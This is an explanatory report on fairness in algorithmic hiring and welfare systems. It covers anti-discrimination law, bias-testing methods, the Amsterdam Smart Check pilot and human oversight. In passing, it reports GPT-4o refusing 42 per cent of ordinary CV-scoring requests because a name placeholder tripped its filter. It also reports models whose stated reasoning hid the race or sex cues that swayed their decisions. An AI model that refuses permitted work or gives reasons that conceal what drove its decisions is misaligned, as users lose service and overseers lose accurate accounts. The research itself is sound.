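### When the base rate is wrong

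The impossibility result takes the base rates as given, but critics reply that discrimination may have produced them. Kleinberg and colleagues describe COMPAS as predicting future arrest, which is different from future crime. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have a higher arrest rate even if they commit no more offences.

Employers have the same problem with managers' ratings. Suppose that only 20 per cent of group A is really unsuitable, as in group B, but the records wrongly class another 300 people as unsuitable because managers rated people like them unfairly. If the system flags those 300 as often as it flags the truly unsuitable, it rejects 210 of them. In total, it then wrongly rejects 360 of the 800 suitable people in group A, or 45 per cent, and only 28 per cent of its rejections are correct. The employer's test would still show a false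 positive rate of 30 per cent and a predictive value of 70 per cent, because the employer checks the predictions against the same unfair ratings.

A base rate can also be accurate and still result from discrimination. If schools or earlier employers shut group A out of training, fewer of its members may be able to do the job today, and better records will not change that. The formula does not determine how much of that earlier injustice the employer should pass on, offset through training, or absorb by holding extra interviews, so the employer has to decide.

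### The legal test in the EU and the UK

Under EU equality law, an employer can justify a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage if it shows that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The test in the UK's Equality Act 2010 is nearly the same, requiring "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Neither law sets a numerical limit like four-fifths, so an impact ratio of 0.85 does not guarantee that a rule is lawful.

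Claimants do not have to explain what causes the disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a promotion test that older and ethnic-minority civil servants failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that the claimants only had to show that the test put their group, and them individually, at a disadvantage. This ruling matters a lot for software whose scores even the vendor may struggle to explain.

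Whether the employer can justify penalising career breaks depends on the alternatives. Cutting 10,000 applications to a number that recruiters can interview is a legitimate aim, though saving money alone would not be enough. Evidence that the tool predicts performance well helps the employer's defence, but the employer would struggle to show that the penalty was necessary if the vendor could ignore career breaks and predict performance almost as well.

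### The American test and the 1978 guidelines

American employment law reached a similar idea through the courts. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a power company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black workers and neither had a significant relation to the job. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this form of liability into the statute in 1991, and a claim that reaches trial now proceeds in three steps:

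1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A low impact ratio can therefore start a case, but evidence that the scores predict performance can defeat it. The main difference from Europe is that an American claimant has to find a better alternative, usually without access to the vendor's model, whereas a European employer has to show that its practice was necessary.

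The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to make the legal test workable. The rule was never a safe harbour, because a difference smaller than its threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if it rests on very few people. The guidelines treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The employer can do so with data showing that scores correlate with important parts of the work, or by showing that the test reproduces parts of the job or measures a trait the job requires.

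### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). A month later the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases. It also stopped funding state agencies that brought such cases, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The EEOC planned to close almost all complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.

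The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, set out the legal argument for this policy on 9 June 2026. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. The Office argues that almost every hiring method affects some groups more than others, so liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. It also argues that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so.

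The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. It bases this reading partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court ruling on voting rights. It would narrow each step of the test. An employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar methods would count as job related from the outset. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that serves the employer just as well, including on cost.

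The worry about incentives is reasonable, since the employer that wrongly rejected 180 more people in group B to reach a ratio of 0.81 did what the Office fears. But American law does not require equal results, because an employer with a low ratio can still win if its test is job-related. The Office replies that validation is too burdensome to be a real defence, and counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items that an employer must document, depending on the method. This is a good argument for simpler paperwork, but a weaker one for reading "business necessity" as convenience or for tying liability to likely intent, since the company in *Griggs* lost without a finding of intent. The Office answers that the facts of that case showed at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

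An intent-based test of discrimination suits software badly. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), the former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows points out that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. She would ask whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. An employer that buys a biased ranking system may not intend to discriminate, but the system still harms the people it wrongly rejects. In June 2026, Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, raised the bias of AI hiring tools when she opposed the agency's new enforcement plan, which gives priority to intentional discrimination.

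Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules. In October 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). It has also sent its proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to finish in November, effective January 2027, and that the change would not bind the other agencies that apply the guidelines. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December.

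Even a final rule would not change Title VII. The EEOC can make binding rules under that statute only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the guidelines never had the force of law. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend the statute or bind the courts. Rejected applicants can still sue, and Crowell & Moring expects the EEOC to send them to court without investigating. The opinion does not address age discrimination, which is central to the lawsuit against the hiring-software vendor Workday.

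State law has moved the other way. Epstein Becker Green report that New York and New Jersey expanded disparate-impact liability in December 2025, and that Illinois and Maryland passed bills to codify it. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised it. The employer therefore faces much the same legal risk over its Denver vacancy as before, though a federal investigation is now unlikely.

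Employers may still read the retreat as permission to stop measuring. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), labour economists said that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years. They advised against stopping, because an employer that faces a lawsuit needs the data to defend itself. Lawyers interviewed for the same article expect the opinion to be used as a basis for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. If the Court did, employers' duties could change far more than they have so far.

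### Choosing by the harm at stake

The law gives an employer a reason to track the impact ratio, but a low ratio does not show who suffers from the system's mistakes. A deployer should first identify who loses most when the system is wrong, then prioritize the measure that counts those losses.

| Harm at stake | Measure to put first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people lose an opportunity | False positive rate, alongside the impact ratio | Job applications, loans |
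| Innocent people face a penalty | False positive rate, with predictive value as a check on each flag | Benefit fraud |
| People in need go without help | False negative rate | Medical treatment |
| A score sets a price or guides someone's judgment | Calibration | Insurance premiums |
| The outcome records are themselves suspect | Impact ratio and similar treatment | Hiring based on managers' ratings |

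The size of the harm matters as well as its frequency. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives people rated high risk a heavy penalty and everyone else a light one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the gap between the penalties multiplied by the gap between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose a benefits agency stops payments of €500 a month for a year whenever its model flags a family, and the false positive rates are 30 per cent for one group and 7.5 per cent for another. Honest families in the worse-treated group lose an average of €1,350 more each (0.225 × €6,000). If officials check the file before payments stop, a wrongly flagged family might suffer no more than a few days of worry, even with the same error rates.

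A false negative can matter more than a false positive. Chouldechova cites estimates that in criminal justice it costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much. Such estimates depend heavily on whose losses they include, so a deployer that uses one should say whose losses it has counted.

For the employer with 10,000 applications a week, the false positive rate matches the bookkeeper's complaint best, but the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It could estimate the rate by interviewing a random sample of them. It can calculate the impact ratio immediately if it has data on applicants' groups and enough people in each. It should track both measures and investigate any impact ratio below 0.8, but it shouldn't treat a higher ratio as proof of fairness.

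The employer should also write down which measures it will use, and how large a gap it would act on, before anyone sees the results. ProPublica and Northpointe could each cite a correct figure, and a vendor with half a dozen measures to choose from will usually find one that makes its product look fair.

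## Testing a system for bias and reducing what the test finds

Once the employer has written down its measures, it can test the ranking system before the system rejects anybody. It can run a few months of old applications through the system, hide the scores from recruiters, and compare the results between groups. The comparison will mislead if the system predicts the wrong thing, so the employer should first check what it predicts.

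### Checking the predicted outcome

The best-known failure of this kind is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, but Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

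*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that comparing accuracy between the groups would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they could compare the scores with a second outcome, signs of uncontrolled illness. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients and helped build a new prediction target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. The business school Chicago Booth reports that this cut the bias by more than 80 per cent on one measure.

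*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper on the same case, argues that the choice of inputs matters too. For example, distance from the nearest clinic might improve a prediction of cost, because people who live far away see doctors less often, but it would also lower the scores of sick people in remote places.

An employer can copy the method on a small scale, for example by giving a short bookkeeping exercise to a random sample of past applicants, including rejected ones, and comparing the results of men and women who had the same score from the system. If women with 61 points do the exercise as well as men with 68, the system's target undervalues women, and later adjustments will not fully fix that.

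### Getting data on groups

The employer also has to know who belongs to which group. The most reliable way to find out is to ask applicants in a voluntary questionnaire that recruiters cannot see. Some applicants will leave it blank, and those who fear discrimination may be the most likely to do so. The employer can at least check whether people who answered pass more often than people who did not.

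If applicants have not stated their ethnicity, an analyst can estimate it from their names and addresses. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, and that a Black person is twice as likely as anyone else to live in the applicant's area. The address doubles the odds that the applicant is Black from 1.5 to 3, which raises the estimated probability from 60 to 75 per cent. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names are imperfect signals because they also convey education, income and citizenship. An analyst cannot infer disability from a name.

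Wrong guesses about which group people belong to tend to hide discrimination. If two equally large groups have pass rates of 50 and 40 per cent, and the analyst puts a random fifth of each in the wrong group, the measured rates will be 48 and 42 per cent, a gap of six points instead of ten.

EU privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so the employer can test the bookkeeper's complaint under the ordinary GDPR rules. For ethnicity or disability it needs a further legal basis, and the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act widened one. As the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), only providers of high-risk systems could previously rely on the Act to use such data against bias. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now lets deployers do so as well, along with providers of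 other AI systems. Both must be dealing with bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Anyone who relies on the article must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under strict and documented controls.
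- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

The EDPB and EDPS had asked for the permission to stay narrow and strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. The article does not require testing, so an employer that doesn't want to know whether its system is biased can still choose not to collect the data.

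The ban on access by others creates a practical problem, because the employer has the applicants' data and the vendor has the model. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists got around a similar obstacle when they examined the city's welfare model. They designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own records and shared only totals for each group. A vendor and an employer could do the same. The deletion rule is a harder problem, because a system needs repeated checks after release and each one may require fresh data.

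### How many people a test needs

A small test can miss a large gap. For two groups of equal size with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, so the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when no gap exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the test detects a real gap of this size four times out of five. To tell a pass rate of 50 per cent from one of 40 per cent, the employer needs 385 people per group, since (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 = 384.2.

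With 50 people per group, the employer would detect the same gap about one time in six. A vendor's report of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the vendor also states how many people were in the test. Halving the gap, to 50 against 45 per cent, roughly quadruples the number of people needed, to about 1,560 per group. Guessing people's ethnicity also raises the number needed, to about 1,075 per group if it shrinks the measured gap to 48 against 42 per cent.

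An employer with 10,000 applications a week can easily compare men and women. Testing smaller groups takes longer, although a very large comparison group roughly halves the number needed from the smaller group, to about 190 in the 50-against-40 example. If 2 per cent of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, one week supplies 200 of them, enough for the test. Women over 50 from that minority might number 20 a week, so testing how the system treats them would take about ten weeks.

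Merging small groups reaches the required sample size sooner but can hide disparities. If one minority passes at 60 per cent and another of the same size at 40, their combined rate is 50 per cent, which shows no gap with a majority that also passes at 50. Testing every possible combination of groups produces false alarms: if no real differences exist, twenty comparisons at 5 per cent significance will produce one on average. The employer should choose a few main comparisons in advance and treat any other disparity it finds as a reason for a second test.

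### Changing only the name

If the ranking system uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, the employer can also test it with invented applicants. The employer submits the same CV twice, once under the name Emily and once under the name Ryan, and checks whether the ranking changes. Economists have long used this method to test human recruiters for bias.

Most pairs of applications get the same answer, so bias is measured from the pairs that get different answers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States, with names typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12 per cent of the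 total. An earlier field experiment found a somewhat smaller gap, 1.6 percentage points, among human recruiters at large American companies.

Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

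Pairing makes such small gaps measurable. If the two answers differ in about 6 per cent of pairs, roughly 4,500 pairs are enough to detect a one-percentage-point gap. Detecting the same gap between two separate groups of real applicants, with pass rates near 50 per cent, would take about 39,000 people in each group. Testing thousands of pairs is practical because language model queries are cheap.

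The result of a bias test can depend heavily on the other text in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested several open models and commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, on real IT CVs. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the same models began to favour Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

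Karvonen and Marks suspected that references to diversity in the company's description caused the gap, but it persisted after they cut those phrases. Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

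By contrast, women fare worse in tests that ask models to estimate pay. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, each version for a different person, and asked five models to estimate a salary in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The versions also used different adjectives for men and women, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller experiment with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior expert role. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

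*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man, and that some recommended paying the woman about 89 cents for every dollar paid to the man. Hiring and setting pay are separate tasks, so bias can favour women in one and men in the other. An employer should test the output it will use, with its own vacancies and the live system's exact instructions.

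A bias test should also vary the signals it uses to indicate a person's group, because a test that uses only names can miss differences in how a system responds to dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of indicating that a user is Black. One model, OLMo-2, never inferred from African American dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers differed by dialect more than those of any other model in the study.

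Name swaps also miss most indirect discrimination. If the software marks down every career break, a CV loses the same number of points whether the name on it is Emily or Ryan, so the test shows no gap. To find the penalty, the employer has to remove the break from a set of CVs, see how much the scores rise, and compare groups of real applicants.

A model that passes a bias test may still hold information about race that could affect later decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found no difference by race in its decisions. The model still distinguished internally between Black-sounding and white-sounding names, and when the researchers artificially amplified that difference, nearly all the decisions they targeted flipped. This amplification does not happen in ordinary use, so the experiment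 does not show that real borrowers are harmed. But the researchers also created bias by rewording the instructions and by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's internal values. A vendor that rewords the instructions or retrains the model should therefore repeat the test.

### Removing variables

Employers usually try the simplest remedy first, which is to delete the variable in question, such as applicants' sex. This is less effective when the remaining data include proxies for sex, such as career breaks. An analyst can measure how well the remaining data predict sex by training a second model on them. If that model is right far more than half the time in a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the ranking system can use the same information.

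Hiding names from a language model can greatly reduce gender bias in how it scores CVs. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 Japanese CVs under male and female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and removing the names eliminated nearly all of that advantage. However, GPT-4o refused to answer 42 per cent of the requests with hidden names, because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer that treated a refusal as a low score would have penalised applicants for the model's failure to answer.

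Those CVs differed only in the name, but real CVs contain many more clues to demographic identity. Karvonen and Marks found that mentioning a historically Black college was enough to produce a gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which nine models inferred demographic identity from the prose of CVs without names.

Deleting a variable reduces accuracy only if the variable helped to predict the right outcome. The vendor can retrain the ranking system without the career-break variable and compare the two versions on the same applicants. The result is also relevant to whether the employer can justify in court the penalty for career breaks.

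### Reweighting the data

A vendor can also leave the variables alone and change how much each past case counts in training. The usual method gives every combination of group and outcome this weight:

weight = (group's share × outcome's share) ÷ share of people with both

In the example with two groups of 1,000, half of group A and a fifth of group B were unsuitable, or 35 per cent overall. An unsuitable person in group A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 ÷ 0.25 = 0.7. The weights make the two groups look alike to the software:

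| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 500 × 0.70 = 350 | 200 × 1.75 = 350 |
| Suitable | 500 × 1.30 = 650 | 800 × 0.8125 = 650 |

This is a sensible repair if the records exaggerated how many people in group A were unsuitable. If the records were right, it trains the software on inaccurate data. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, using simulated medical data with accurate records. Reweighting made the rates of missed cases more equal between groups, but partly by raising the rate in the group where the illness was more common. When that group was also a minority, its rate of missed cases rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more untreated people per 10,000 members. This increase accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness.

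Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a vendor could have presented the correction as having no drawbacks. The employer should ask for each group's error rates before and after reweighting, as well as the gap between the groups.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate and still reject different people. A vendor can use this by training a few hundred versions with different settings and inputs, discarding those below a minimum accuracy, and choosing the one with the smallest disparity between groups from the rest. The minimum, perhaps half a percentage point below the most accurate version, limits in advance how much accuracy the vendor can give up.

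When a vendor searches for a version of a hiring system with less disparity, the chosen version's disparity will look smaller than it really is, because some versions do well on any given sample by luck. The vendor therefore needs to test the chosen version on applicants whose data was not used in the search. The search takes computing time and access to the training data, so an employer normally has to require it in the contract.

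In both the United States and Europe, a less discriminatory alternative can defeat an employer's defence, so the results of a search for one have legal value. A documented search that found nothing better supports the employer's case. If the employer never searched, a claimant's expert may present the results of their own search.

### Changing the cut-off

The employer can change the cut-off without the vendor's help. Suppose its 10,000 applicants are half men and half women, with average scores of 60 for men and 57 for women, as in the earlier example. At a cut-off of 75, about 335 men and 180 women pass. Lowering the cut-off to 60 raises the impact ratio from 0.54 to 0.76, but about 4,400 people then pass, and the employer needs another way to choose between them, such as a short work exercise. This takes more of recruiters' time and makes less use of a score that might have been informative.

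Separate cut-offs of 76.3 for men and 73.3 for women would cost less. The employer would still interview about 515 people, and both groups would pass at the same rate. If the scores mean the same for both sexes, the interviewees would be slightly less suitable on average. But a man with 75 points would lose his interview to a woman with 74 because of his sex, which is direct discrimination.

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. EU and UK law generally allow no justification for direct discrimination by sex or ethnicity, apart from narrow exceptions for positive action. For instance, the UK's Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group over an equally qualified candidate, but not as a standing policy.

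Reweighting and searching are easier to defend because the finished system applies one rule to everyone, but courts have hardly tested them. In the New Haven firefighters' case, the US Supreme Court objected to discarding results after people had taken the exam, but accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing an exam. That is a good reason to finish the corrections before release.

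### Instructions and edits inside the model

The easiest remedy for bias in a language model is to add a sentence telling it to ignore race and sex. This barely reduces accuracy, but it does not reliably work. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions and still found gaps in realistic settings. In the Japanese study, telling models to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, though the preference for women weakened somewhat in GPT-4o and grew in Llama 3.3.

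Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal calculations. They fed it texts that differed in race or sex, averaged the internal values for each group, and treated the difference between the averages as the model's representation of that trait. Then, as the model read a CV, they moved the values to the midpoint between the groups, so that every candidate looked neutral on that trait. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The edit is the same for every candidate and can be made without knowing their group, which avoids the legal problem of separate cut-offs.

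The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller version of Gemma 3. MMLU does not measure whether the edited model can still identify a good bookkeeper, so an employer would have to test that separately. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

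### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried most of the recommended precautions on Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers were doing this by hand, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a needless investigation harms the applicant. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

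The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The designers also avoided postcodes and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. These choices could not fix two weaknesses in the training data. The city admitted that its staff had used subjective judgment to decide what counted as "investigation worthy". More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with.

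The city consulted Deloitte and its own data protection officer, who approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates, which persuaded the designers to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 the Participation Council still called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

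The city chose to measure fairness by the percentage of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In a trial on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of people without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. On another measure, the model looked biased against Dutch applicants, because 40 per cent of its flags on them were wrong, compared with 33 per cent for the others.

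The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The data scientists reweighted the training cases to correct the model. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose files had warranted investigation, and more to Western applicants whose files had. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. The correction did not cover other groups, and Lighthouse Reports found that it worsened the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents. Internal tests still suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

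In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. One member of staff checked each flag, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. The earlier bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The journalists report that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the right ones. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam says instead that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives. It also calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but has no such explanation for the reversed bias.

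The sample was probably too small to settle the question. Suppose the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, at 16.5 per cent against 13.5 per cent, which is roughly the error level of the earlier trial. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,200 people of each sex, and the pilot had fewer than 1,600 people in total. Chance could have produced much of the apparent reversal, but it could equally have hidden a larger bias.

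In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because nobody could rule out discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, the extra time would have brought in roughly enough applications to detect a gap of this size. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, objects that stopping the pilot was a decision to return to a biased process. The consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

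Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and adviser to the city, had called for the city to end the project before Groot Wassink acted. He argued that correcting for nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect. He also doubted that a city should use people's past data to predict what they will do, however well it tests the model.

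Berkers and Chen make the stronger argument about fairness, since the city had evidence of bias in both the model and caseworker screening but dropped only the model. But a longer trial would have exposed several thousand more poor applicants to a model that had not clearly proved useful, and de Zwart's objection to profiling them does not depend on the model's error rates. Caseworkers now screen the applications again. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

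## Whether human reviewers catch biased decisions

Testing rarely removes all the bias from a system, and lawmakers rely on people to catch what is left. The AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Rules like this depend on reviewers who can overrule the system noticing when it discriminates and making a fairer decision. Researchers have tested whether reviewers do this in studies of recruiters, bankers, judges, admissions officers and child welfare workers, with mixed results.

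### The argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all these policies fail, for connected reasons:

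1. People cannot reliably do the job. They accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, and when they depart from an algorithm they usually make the result worse.
2. The policies still allow agencies to use an algorithm because a person supervises it, so they make flawed systems look safe.
3. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who signed the decision, although the agency's leaders and the vendor chose and designed the system.

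Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is part of why human review is difficult. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

For the second step, Green cites a 2016 ruling on COMPAS, the risk tool in the ProPublica dispute. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that scores are useless if they are never allowed to change a sentence, and that allowing them to do so brings back the court's concerns about errors and due process.

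His example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and two officers faced discipline. The chief also admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, yet his department had chosen to use it.

Green would keep human reviewers but would not accept their presence as enough to justify using a system. He proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency first explains in a written report why an algorithm suits the decision. The more the decision depends on individual circumstances, and the less rigorously the algorithm has been tested, the weaker the case for using it. If staff will review the output, the agency must run experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff themselves, to show that people can review it, and must keep monitoring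 the staff after launch. The public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency can use the system. A private employer has no such body to ask, but it could run the same experiments on its own recruiters.

The evidence for the second and third steps is mostly individual cases. Green does not measure how often agencies adopt a bad system because a human will check it, or what they would do without the rule. The first step is easier to test, and later experiments have tested it directly on discrimination.

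### Reviewers working with a biased system

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran one of these experiments for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

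The researchers trained two kinds of system on the results. The "generic" system used sex and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system ignored sex and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. The researchers warned the group with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

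Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic system, the professionals favoured men, and their choices also shifted against Italians. They followed the fair system no more than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

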